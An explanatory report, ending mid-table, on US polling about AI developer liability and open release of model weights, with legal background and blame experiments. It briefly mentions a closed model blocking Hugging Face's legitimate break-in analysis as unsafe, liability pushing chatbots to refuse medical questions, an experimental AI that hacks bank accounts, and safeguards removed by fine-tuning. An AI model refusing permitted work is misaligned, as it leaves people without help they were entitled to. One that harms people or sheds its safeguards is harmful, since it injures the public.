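# Public opinion on liability for AI developers and on open release of models

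## Liability, open release and opinion polls: the basic terms

Since 2023, pollsters have asked the public, mostly in the United States, how the law should treat companies that build artificial intelligence. They have asked whether a company should be liable, meaning legally required to pay, when its AI system injures someone, and whether it should be free to release a powerful AI model openly, meaning that anyone can download it. Pollsters have asked about liability far more often, so there is much less evidence on open release. Legislatures and governments have been deciding both matters during the same period.

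Most of the systems at issue run on large general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. A model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, computers adjust the numbers inside the function, called weights, until the outputs become useful. A model often has billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

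### Who pays when a chatbot gives harmful advice

Suppose a health website offers a chatbot. A woman describes her symptoms, the chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and she stays at home when she should have gone to hospital, which leaves her with a lasting injury. The developer is the company or person that trained the model. The deployer, in this case the website, is the business or body that offers or applies a model made by someone else. The user is the woman, who asked the question and acted on the answer. Who pays for her treatment depends largely on the legal rule.

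Negligence is liability for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. To win, the woman would have to show that a company was careless and that its carelessness led to her injury. For example, the developer might have skipped tests of medical answers, or the website might have ignored complaints about earlier mistakes. A developer that took reasonable care would owe her nothing, even though the answer was wrong. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. But courts recognize a duty to avoid causing purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a consumer defrauded by a chatbot might have no claim against a careless developer.

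Carelessness is hard to prove while the AI industry has few settled safety practices to measure a company against. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing, much as it has in computer security (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

Strict liability makes a company liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. If it applied in full, the woman would need to show only that the chatbot's answer caused her injury, and the developer's careful testing would be no defense. *Product Liability*, a chapter in a university textbook, gives the usual reasons: some products injure people however careful the maker is, and the injured need a way to get compensation.

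Products liability is the form of strict liability most likely to apply to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the injured person generally has to prove that a company sold a product commercially, that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. A wrong diagnosis might not count as a defect. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot is a "product", since many American courts used to reserve the word for tangible things such as cars and drugs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a chatbot's conversations with a minor, a federal court in Florida accepted that the chatbot was a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but dismissed the parts of the product claim that rested on the chatbot's words. The parties later agreed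 to settle.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product for the purposes of no-fault liability and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026.

A liability shield, or safe harbor, is a legal rule that protects a company from some lawsuits, often in return for meeting stated conditions. For example, a law might bar injury suits against any developer that had published a safety plan. If the chatbot's developer had published one, the woman could not recover damages from it, perhaps even if she proved it was careless, depending on the law's exceptions. She might still be able to sue the website, but if the shield also covered deployers, she would bear the cost herself. American vaccine makers already have protection from many suits, and the legal scholar Nora Freeman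 Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan cites, credits that protection with reviving vaccine research and the vaccine market.

The main dispute over strict liability is how it would affect useful products. When a chatbot helps someone reach a correct diagnosis, its developer earns only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan argues that if the developer had to pay for every wrong diagnosis, it would have good reason to make the chatbot refuse all medical questions. Defenders of strict liability, such as the law professor Gabriel Weil, reply that governments can subsidize the benefits directly and leave developers to pay for the harm. But under a general subsidy, the developer would still have the same reason to refuse a particular risky question. Ramakrishnan is nonetheless open to a narrower strict liability rule for flagrant failures, such as a chatbot that endorses a user's psychotic delusions.

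People also disagree about which company should be liable for the harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and has said that regulators should focus on the finished device. *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, an essay in the American magazine The Argument, replies that consumer chatbots are carefully designed products, and that nearly everyone uses them through the company that built and controls the model. In those cases the developer also provides the service, so blame is fairly simple to assign. It is harder to assign when a deployer alters the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly retrains a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may properly have to pay for the resulting misdiagnosis, and he doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless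 the developer had reason to distrust the university.

### Ways of releasing a model

Closed release is the most common way to release frontier models. People use the model through a website or app, or pay for an interface that connects it to their own software, while the weights stay on computers the developer controls. The developer can therefore watch for suspicious requests, fix faults, and cut off customers who break the rules.

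With open weights, the developer publishes the model's learned numbers, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also release the training code and either the training data or a detailed account of it. This additional material matters most to people who want to study how a model works. For example, researchers using Olmo, which the research institute Ai2 released on these terms, inserted new information into the training data and observed what the model retained. Polls usually use "open source" loosely to mean open weights.

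Some arrangements fall in between. A developer might give trusted researchers the weights while everyone else uses the model through a website, or let the operators of critical infrastructure try a model before the public does.

A developer cannot take back published weights, because deleting the original file does not affect other people's copies. Each copy runs on its owner's machine or on rented computers, so the developer does not see the requests and cannot fix any faults it discovers. The owner can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples, to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Ramakrishnan writes that this takes only "a modicum of technical sophistication", and researchers have not yet found safeguards that reliably survive it. Users can sometimes trick closed models into ignoring their rules, but the developer can respond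 when that happens.

One argument for releasing model weights openly is that it takes some control of the market away from a few large developers and lets less wealthy groups take part in research, as the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, observed in a 2024 report. Open weights also let people use a model without sending their data to another company, and they help outside researchers, because much of the work on how models function internally requires the weights. They can also provide an alternative when a closed model refuses a task. In 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an agent running on OpenAI models when the closed model it was using blocked the analysis as unsafe. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai and kept the sensitive data on its own systems, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source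 AI Debate*.

The main argument against open release is that people can misuse the models. Criminals can remove the safeguards, and WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in 2026 that people can already download models that never refuse a request. Developers also may not know everything a model can do when they publish it, since users sometimes find better ways to draw out its abilities later. Malfunctions are another concern. If a developer learns that its chatbot has been encouraging suicidal users, it can repair a closed model but not the copies people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of policy in several jurisdictions, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

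### How liability bears on release

Now suppose the developer of the health chatbot has published the model's weights. A stranger removes the safeguards and offers the altered model online as an uncensored medical adviser, and someone follows its advice and dies. The stranger may be anonymous, abroad or without money, so the family's lawyers will probably seek compensation from the developer. If the law makes the developer pay regardless of the precautions it took, publishing weights exposes it to claims from uses it cannot see, which gives it a reason to keep the model closed. Such claims would also be hard to insure against, because the model could be modified in so many ways.

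A negligence rule weakens this incentive without removing it. The developer could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care before release, but a court might decide that publishing a dangerous model with removable safeguards was itself careless.

Legislators could place duties on the people who modify models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a policy paper, notes that these people can weaken a model's safety features and so defeat rules aimed at the original developer, but that they are so numerous and varied that they would be hard to regulate directly. Legislators could also shield the developers of some open models from suits over misuse by others. Wong recommended broad protection of this kind for developers of lower-risk open-source models, such as educational tools, in a 2025 proposal for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, described in *The Open-Weight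 Paradox* (2026).

Existing rules already treat some open releases differently, depending on whether the release is commercial. If a teenager downloads an open model and it induces self-harm, American products liability almost certainly does not apply if the developer had no commercial motive for publishing it, though negligence still can. The European directive similarly exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so as not to "hamper innovation or research", according to the European Union's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), the law professor Bryan Choi objects to any general exemption for openness. He argues that the supposed immunity of open-source developers draws on a discredited theory that charities need not pay for the harm they do.

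A person can therefore tell one pollster that developers should pay for any harm their models cause, and tell another that developers should be free to publish those models, without noticing that liability would discourage developers from publishing. Asking about liability and publication in separate questions will not reveal this tension.

### Reading a poll

A poll's toplines are its published question wordings and overall percentages. They are the place to start because headlines tend to omit details that matter here. For example, The Argument's pollsters asked whether companies should be legally liable when people follow a chatbot's advice and come to harm. Someone who answers yes may mean that companies should be liable only if they were careless (negligence) or even if they weren't (strict liability). "Companies" could also mean developers, deployers or both.

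Net support is the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. If 48 percent of respondents favor a bill, 27 percent oppose it and 25 percent are not sure, net support is 21 points. A poll with 60 percent in favor, 39 percent against and 1 percent not sure has the same net support, but a majority of the whole sample favors the bill only in the second poll. Net support is useful for comparing questions, but it doesn't show how many people are undecided. Chance variation in who responds also generally affects net support more than either percentage alone.

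Excluding "not sure" answers from the first example raises support from 48 to 64 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Some pollsters don't offer a "not sure" option, which pushes people without a view to pick a side. A large undecided group may mean that the subject is unfamiliar or that the question was confusing, and readers can't tell which from the toplines alone. It also helps to check whether a reported total combines "strongly support" with "somewhat support", since most of that support may be lukewarm.

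Polls also differ in whom their percentages describe. A sample of American adults is meant to represent everyone aged 18 or over, including people who cannot vote or never do. Registered voters are people who are on the electoral rolls or say they are. Likely voters are people a pollster expects to vote in a particular election, and pollsters judge this differently, using stated intentions, voting history or some combination. Likely voters tend to be older than adults as a whole, so the two groups can give different answers to the same question. Adults are the better guide to what the country thinks, but a legislator worried about the next election may care more about likely voters.

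## Who the public says should pay for harm caused by AI

Between 2023 and 2025, three organizations asked national samples of Americans whether AI companies should be liable for harm, and 59 to 84 percent said yes, depending on the poll. The questions differed too much for these figures to show a trend. It is also unclear from the answers how many supporters would make a company pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

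### Four polls on liability

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, commissioned the earliest poll, an online YouGov survey of 1,118 voters from September 2 to 6, 2023. According to AIPI's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73 percent believed that AI companies should be liable for harms from technology they create and 11 percent believed they should not. The other 16 percent presumably weren't sure. The press release gives only a very broad paraphrase of the question. One respondent might have pictured a chatbot that misdiagnoses a patient, and another a fraudster who uses AI to imitate someone's daughter on the phone.

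In February 2024 AIPI asked 1,103 voters about a narrower kind of harm, the use of AI models to generate fake political content. Its press release, *Poll*, reports that 84 percent thought companies should be liable if people use their models this way, and 4 percent thought they should not. The month before, New Hampshire residents had received automated calls in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the Democratic primary.

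Support was lower for a law that would make AI companies liable if people used their models to create political deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Seventy percent of the same voters supported the law and 13 percent opposed it. Net support was 57 points, compared with 80 for the previous question, although the two questions describe nearly the same rule. One possible reason is that people can say a company "should be liable" to mean that it did wrong, whereas their answers about legislation also reflect doubts about legislators. Some respondents may also have thought that existing law was enough.

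Voters were also less sure about ElevenLabs, the voice-software maker involved in the New Hampshire calls. Sixty-six percent supported holding it liable, 14 percent opposed this, and the remaining fifth took neither side. (The release's opening paragraph puts support at more than 80 percent, but 66 is the safer figure because the itemized list gives it together with the opposing share.) Many respondents had probably never heard of ElevenLabs, and people often endorse a principle more readily than they apply it to a particular company.

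The third poll came from Demand Progress, an American advocacy group. The Bullfinch Group surveyed 2,000 adults online for it from September 6 to 11, 2025, including 1,700 registered voters. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives the full question, which asked respondents to choose the statement closest to their opinion on "liability protections for AI companies". One option was that people who suffer from "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" by AI systems should be able to hold developers, deployers or both liable for damages. The other was that Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, such as "helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Among registered voters, 62 percent chose liability, 20 percent chose protection and 18 percent were unsure. Among all adults,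 the figures were 59, 20 and 21 percent.

The example makes the option against liability much harder to choose. A respondent who thought Congress should protect a developer from lawsuits over bad tax advice could only say so by picking a statement that would also protect a company whose product helped a terrorist. The option in favor of liability contains no comparable example, such as a small company going bankrupt over a single wrong answer. The published questionnaire also begins with a question about whether AI could be used to develop biological, chemical, radioactive or nuclear weapons, or to blackmail users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, they had already been thinking about weapons when they reached the one on liability.

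The two statements also cover different harms, so someone who wants companies to pay for helping with a chemical weapon but not for a mistaken recommendation had no suitable answer except "unsure". People who want to leave the law as it is would probably have chosen liability, because injured people can already sue a careless company for negligence. The 62 percent is therefore better evidence of opposition to a liability shield than of support for stricter law.

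It's hard to tell how much the weapons example mattered, because Demand Progress did not publish a version without it. Even with the example, the figure for liability wasn't unusually high. In February 2024, AIPI asked voters more directly about such a case, and 67 percent said a company should be liable if someone used its model to help create a virus. A poll that describes a liability shield without any example might find more support for it, or more people who are unsure.

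Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans*, a press release attacking Senator Ted Cruz's approach to AI, reports that 62 percent of voters believe people harmed by "false, misleading or illegal" AI recommendations should be able to hold AI companies liable. The sponsor's sentence announcing this result omits the weapons example, so someone who read only that sentence would not know what the other 38 percent had rejected or been unsure about.

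The small difference between registered voters and all adults implies a large difference between registered voters and unregistered adults. If the 1,700 voters are a subset of the 2,000 adults, about 42 percent of the remaining 300 chose liability, 20 percent chose protection and 38 percent were unsure. Rounding could move these estimates by around six points. Even so, unregistered adults seem to have been about twice as likely as registered voters to be unsure, and about as likely to support protection.

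The highest figure for liability over ordinary chatbot advice comes from The Argument, also in 2025. Seventy-nine percent of respondents said companies "definitely" or "probably" should be legally liable if following their chatbots' advice leads to harmful outcomes. In its article, the magazine combines the two answers and does not report how the remaining 21 percent divided between opposition and uncertainty. People who answered "probably" may have had exceptions in mind, such as a user who ignored a clear warning.

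### Which standard of liability

Taken literally, The Argument's question describes strict liability, although some respondents may have assumed that the maker of a chatbot that gives harmful advice must have been careless. The magazine also found that 73 percent of respondents thought chatbots giving financial advice should meet the same legal standards as licensed financial advisers, and 75 percent said the same about medical advice. The usual standard for doctors is negligence, measured against the care a competent doctor would have taken, so a doctor generally isn't liable for a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

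This is hard to reconcile with the 79 percent who would make companies liable when advice leads to harm. If everyone answered both questions, at least 54 percent must have agreed with both that statement and the professional standard for medical advice, yet the two rules give opposite results for the reasonable but wrong diagnosis. The simplest explanation is that most people weren't choosing between legal rules. They may have meant that companies shouldn't escape responsibilities that a human adviser would have. Respondents could also have taken "the same legal standards" to mean other things, such as requiring a license or a duty to put the client's interests first.

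The question about medical advice doesn't mention the downside of applying the standard. The Argument's writer favors liability for AI companies, but not in every area where voters want it. The writer notes that chatbots have saved lives by telling people to go to the emergency room, and that fear of lawsuits could end such advice. The poll did not test whether respondents would still support the standard after reading this.

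The professional standard is the only legal standard of liability that these polls name. AIPI's published results concern liability in general or for particular misuses. Demand Progress asked about a right to sue for "faulty" recommendations, which could mean that the company was careless or only that the answer was bad. Later polls on bills in California and Illinois asked about liability tied to more specific duties and exemptions. None of the four polls described here asked respondents to choose between strict liability and negligence. To do that, a pollster could describe a developer that tested its health chatbot thoroughly and ask whether the developer should still pay when the chatbot gets a diagnosis wrong.

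### The company or the user

Many of the harms in these polls involve a person who misuses the AI. In the New Hampshire case, someone chose to imitate the president's voice, and a company might reasonably say that this person should pay. AIPI describes its February 2024 results as support for holding AI companies liable "rather than just individuals". The word "just" matters because a respondent can want both the company and the individual to be liable. The 84 percent rejected the idea that responsibility ends with the user, but they did not say how a court should divide the damages.

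AIPI's question about the virus has a similar problem. Its press release describes the 13 percent as people who think "just the individual" should be liable, and later as people who think the company should not be. Those positions are nearly the same when the user is a would-be terrorist, since almost nobody would excuse that person, but they differ when the user is innocent. If a patient follows bad medical advice from a chatbot, a respondent might think neither the company nor the patient did anything wrong.

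Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 1,000 American adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12 percent gave first place to the platform that carried the content, while 32 percent ranked it second, 34 percent third and 21 percent last. Its average rank was about 2.6, close to the 2.5 that random ordering would give. The full results are therefore less favorable to platforms than the headline suggests. Most respondents thought another party was more responsible, but a ranking cannot show whether they would also make the platform pay.

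AIPI has also asked respondents to choose between approaches to regulation, one of which puts all responsibility on users. It first did so in a survey of 1,228 people from January 19 to 21, 2025. Under the approach labeled "No regulation", users would be responsible for using models for illegal activity, and the producers would face no additional regulation. Under the alternative, companies would have to adopt safety measures, and could release their most advanced models only after a government board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks. Seven percent of respondents chose the approach that puts responsibility on users, 73 percent chose the safety mandates and 20 percent were not sure.

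AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports how 1,007 likely voters answered a similar question on June 10 and 11, 2026. Eight percent chose to leave responsibility with users, 78 percent chose "regulatory guardrails" and 14 percent were not sure. The increase from 73 to 78 percent is weak evidence that opinion changed, because the later sample consisted of likely voters and AIPI had removed the government board from the guardrails option, which probably made that option easier to accept.

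Neither result shows support for lawsuits against developers. The alternative is a package of safety rules that a company must follow before anything goes wrong, and it does not mention courts, victims or damages. Someone who opposes all lawsuits against developers could choose it because they want mandatory safety measures. Someone who dislikes regulation but thinks injured people should be able to sue has no good option, even though liability is often proposed as a substitute for regulation. The option that puts responsibility on users refers only to illegal activity, so it has little to do with cases where a chatbot gives a law-abiding person bad advice.

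AIPI also paired the approach that leaves responsibility with users against other alternatives, and support for it varied a good deal. In the table's two data center questions, this approach would also allow companies to build data centers in the respondent's community.

| Survey | Alternative to leaving responsibility with users | Users responsible | Alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
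| January 2025 | Safety mandates, with a government board certifying models before release | 7% | 73% | 20% |
| January 2025 | Temporary ban on AI systems larger than existing ones | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| June 2026 | Safety mandates, without the board | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than existing ones | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| June 2026 | No new data centers in the community | 21% | 57% | 22% |
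| June 2026 | Data centers allowed, with guardrails on AI | 6% | 73% | 20% |

In June 2026, between 6 and 21 percent of the same respondents chose the approach, depending on the alternative they were offered. Some of those who chose it over a ban on building more powerful AI preferred safety rules to both, so the 8 percent is not a stable count of Americans who believe that only users should be responsible. Even when the alternative was the ban, no more than 21 percent chose the approach.

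### Party differences

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on liability. In AIPI's February 2024 survey, 74 percent of Democrats, 71 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of independents supported the law on political deepfakes. The Argument found that Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters gave about the same answers, and that answers differed little by race, sex, income or education. Older voters were more likely to say that companies should "definitely" be liable.

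The forced-choice question shows the same pattern. In January 2025, 74 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred safety mandates to leaving responsibility with users. By June 2026, the figures were 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans. With about 350 people in each party group, that gap could be due to chance.

A ban on more powerful AI divides the parties more than liability does. When a ban was the alternative in January 2025, 47 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans chose it. In June 2026, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose it, while about a quarter of Republicans preferred to leave responsibility with users. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 points. The gap suggests that AI policy can become partisan in some areas while agreement holds in others. The Argument's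 writer warned that liability could also become partisan, and recalled once writing that Covid-19 did not seem very polarized yet.

### Polls in the autumn of 2026

Concern about AI companies was high in September 2026, but the main results from that month are about preventing harm rather than who should pay for it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). People with that worry could favor inspections, fines, lawsuits or a pause in development.

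*AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, but it also gives no result on liability. A large majority favored making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development, and 74 percent did not trust the industry's leaders. The article quotes Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, who said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about future AI threatening humans. This fits the earlier results on deepfakes, where voters recognized that a person had misused the AI and still wanted the company to be liable.

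### Experiments on blame

A poll question usually names a company and asks whether it should be liable. Researchers have also run experiments in which people read a detailed story and judge everyone involved, sometimes including the AI itself. These experiments can show how answers change when the researchers alter the story. The participants in the experiments below came from Prolific, a website where people complete studies for pay, so the percentages and averages do not represent the public.

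In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. The polls above all sampled Americans, so this study comes closest to providing evidence from outside the United States. In the basic version, a user told the AI to make money and the AI chose to do so by hacking. Fifty participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, giving the AI an average of 78 and the user 45. The standardized effect size was 0.66, meaning the average gap was about two-thirds as large as the typical variation in that gap from one participant to another. Psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

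The researchers then varied how much the AI decided for itself, using about 160 new participants, and found that blame depended most on whether the user had asked for the harmful act. When the user explicitly ordered the hacking, blame shifted sharply to the user, who averaged 87 against 47 for the AI (effect size 0.96). When the AI chose both the goal and the method, it averaged 73 and the user 49 (effect size 0.44), almost the same as when the user had set the harmless goal of making money.

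Neither version included the developer. When Carro and Lagnado added one to the story, participants judged it to be a strong cause of the harm, even though it was furthest removed from the hacking. They also rated the user as less of a cause than before, but their rating of the AI did not fall. A poll question that names the developer may therefore make the user seem less responsible than one that leaves the developer out. However, the ratings measured who caused the harm, which is different from who should pay for it, and they did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could give everyone a high score.

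In work by Lima and colleagues, described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), respondents assigned responsibility for harm caused by machines to both developers and users, but expected developers to pay more. People may think companies can better afford to pay, but research on American juries suggests another explanation. In a study by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, and were also more suspicious of the people who had been injured. Hans found no support for the simple idea that jurors punish companies for being rich.

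The way pollsters describe AI might change whom people hold responsible. Asking about "harm AI causes" rather than "harm people cause with AI" makes the AI sound more like an independent actor than a tool. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 815 Americans who had no background in computer science. Participants read several pages about either large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, or the recommendation systems that suggest videos and products. Half of the articles used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and the others described the same facts in more mechanical terms. Before and after reading, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself were for harm in short scenarios, such as one where a restaurant's chatbot gives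 the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the place closed.

Across both technologies, the evidence suggested that the human-like language had little or no effect on the ranking of the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI. The results for language models alone were less conclusive and supported "no effect" only for the developer or deployer.

Ninety-seven of the participants read more alarming articles, about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing, but their rankings of the user and the developer hardly changed. Their answers about the developer or deployer were about 3.3 times as likely if the articles had no effect as if they had one, and their answers about the user were about 4.8 times as likely. This is moderate evidence, from a single session and a sample that was younger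 and more Democratic than the country. It suggests that frightening news could make people more worried about AI without changing how they compare the developer with the user.

American law does not treat an AI system as a person who can be sued, so a ranking that includes the AI has no direct legal equivalent. Nguyen and colleagues studied how people reassign the blame they would give to the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors and gave each two of four cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. The participants first divided fault by percentage among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

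About 36 percent of the participants had given the AI some of the fault. When they had to reassign it, some went to the victim or the user rather than the company in 27 to 73 percent of cases, depending on how the transfer is measured. The experiment treated the developer and the deployer as a single company, on the grounds that two businesses would probably settle their shares by contract, so it cannot show whether participants would rather make the developer or the deployer pay.

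Shifting even a little of the fault to the victim can cost them a lot of money. Suppose someone loses $100,000 and a juror moves five percentage points of the fault from the AI to them. In most American states, a victim who is only slightly at fault loses a matching share of the compensation, so this victim would receive $95,000. But in the few states that still use the older rule of contributory negligence, a victim who is even slightly at fault may receive nothing. Nguyen and colleagues explained rules of this kind to some participants and showed them how each division of fault would affect the payments. These participants rarely changed their answers enough to affect whether the victim was paid or whether a defendant became liable for the whole sum.

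Shifting blame to the user can also leave the victim without full compensation, because the user may have no money. The researchers therefore suggest a narrow exception for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Victims could recover the full amount still due to them from any of these defendants who was partly at fault. In practice, the company would often pay the user's share as well as its own. That would be closer to what most poll respondents seem to want, although none of the pollsters above asked whether a company should pay for someone else's share of the fault.

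## What the public says about releasing powerful models openly

The best evidence of American opinion on open release is a single poll question from September 2023. Forty-seven percent of voters opposed open sourcing powerful AI models, 23 percent supported it, and about 30 percent took neither side. Later polls touch on the subject mostly through questions about foreign enemies, criminals or the power of large companies.

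### The 2023 question

The question about open release came from the same YouGov survey of 1,118 voters in which 73 percent said AI companies should be liable for harm. The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, correctly reports that opponents outnumbered supporters two to one, but opponents were not a majority. The share of undecided voters was about twice as large as on the liability question.

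The release paraphrases the question. In a note at the end, AIPI writes that it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision" because it expected most respondents not to know what weights are.

Leaving "open source" unexplained may have affected the answers more than slightly. A respondent who knew about open-source software might have pictured volunteers checking published code for bugs, and another might have thought the term just meant free to use. Neither would necessarily have known that a developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. Explaining this would probably have increased opposition, while explaining that open models help researchers and small companies would probably have increased support.

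The word "powerful" also suggests danger and leaves unclear which models are included. Someone might oppose publishing the most capable model in the world but not mind a small one that runs on a laptop. Developers have published much more capable models since 2023, so some respondents may have been objecting to the release of models that anyone can now download.

Few respondents could have read much about the subject by then. In *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*, Paris, Guo and Moon examined 223 articles on openness in AI from six newspapers in the United States, France and China. Only 16 of the articles appeared before June 2023. At least 73 appeared in the first three months of 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, compared with 59 in all of 2024. The articles often used terms such as "open source" inaccurately and tended to present openness as all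 or nothing. People who have followed the news since 2023 may therefore have stronger opinions about open release but no clearer idea of what it involves.

The same 1,118 voters answered a broader question more decisively. Sixty-five percent gave priority to keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors and 22 percent to providing its benefits to everyone, according to a second AIPI press release. The permissive share was almost the same as on open sourcing, but the restrictive share was 18 points higher. Many people who had no view on open sourcing apparently chose the cautious answer once AIPI mentioned bad actors.

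### AIPI's polls in the summer of 2024

AIPI surveyed 1,040 Americans in late June 2024 and shared the results with TIME, which wrote that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI. TIME published figures on exports, the speed of development and competition with China, but none on open-source AI.

Sixty-three percent of respondents said it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, and 14 percent disagreed. Support was higher among Republicans (73 percent) than Democrats (59 percent). Published weights are available in almost every country at once, so a consistent supporter of the export ban would also oppose publishing the same models. But "export" suggests a sale to a particular buyer, so many respondents probably didn't think of open release.

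In January 2025, AIPI asked about an export ban again and gave arguments on both sides, including the objection that export controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". The result was almost identical, with 63 percent for the ban and 15 percent against. Concern for open source therefore doesn't seem to have changed many minds, although it was a brief point in a long question that also warned about terrorists using American models for biological attacks. AIPI's figure isn't unusual, since Axios (2024) reported in December on a separate poll that found 62 percent support for banning exports of AI products to hostile countries.

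The June 2024 question on speed touched on release, but it combined withholding dangerous tools with caution in general. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach", which meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use, to moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be first to have extremely powerful AI. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara's description of that choice doesn't mention releasing anything, so AIPI's result may also have had little to do with release.

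Half of the voters in the June 2024 poll also thought the United States should use its lead in AI to prevent any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Twenty-three percent preferred that the United States build powerful AI as fast as possible and outpace China. Open release would make the first policy harder to enforce because other countries could build on the published weights, but this wasn't part of the question as TIME describes it.

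In July 2024, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people about positions associated with Donald Trump's campaign. JD Vance, Trump's running mate, had argued that open source could counter political bias in AI. Only 31 percent agreed, according to *What voters want on AI from Trump*, a POLITICO newsletter (Robertson, 2024). The figure appears to cover only Trump voters, who were presumably the most inclined to agree with Vance. Robertson doesn't say how many of the other 69 percent disagreed and how many were unsure. On a question about easing regulations on power generation for AI, 30 percent of Trump voters were unsure, so the share who disagreed with Vance may have been much lower than 69 percent. People could also reject his argument and still support open source for other reasons, such as lower prices.

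Respondents to the July poll also chose between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure models that might protect free speech. They preferred keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points, which Robertson took as a sign that few people shared the free-speech case for open-source AI. But the question seems to have described one kind of model as less secure, a description that supporters of open release dispute. They argue that outside experts can find and fix more faults when they can inspect a model.

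### Misuse or concentrated power

A poll of 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14, 2024 compared the main worry about open models with the main worry about closed ones. Fifty-four percent were more concerned about bad actors using AI for malicious purposes, and 31 percent were mainly worried about the concentration of power within Big Tech and closed-source models. The poll was mostly about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI, according to its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. His involvement makes it more likely that respondents saw a fair version of the case for openness.

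The margin was 23 points, almost the same as the 24-point margin against open sourcing a year earlier, but only about 15 percent took neither side. The similar margins could easily be a coincidence, because the two polls asked different questions of different populations.

The question measures which danger worries people more, so the 31 percent who chose Big Tech don't necessarily support open release. Some might prefer to break up the companies. Similarly, someone more worried about bad actors might see little good in keeping models closed if they think criminals can misuse closed models almost as easily. Still, nearly a third of voters put concentrated power first when the pollsters offered it as a concern.

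### Keeping AI from America's enemies

AIPI has repeatedly asked people whether their priority for AI policy is keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies or giving developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share choosing the first goal rose from 52 to 71 percent, while the share choosing the second fell from 27 to 17 percent.

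| Survey | Sample | First goal as worded | Enemies | Freedom | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 1,228 respondents | Keep "powerful AI models" from enemies | 52% | 27% | 21% |
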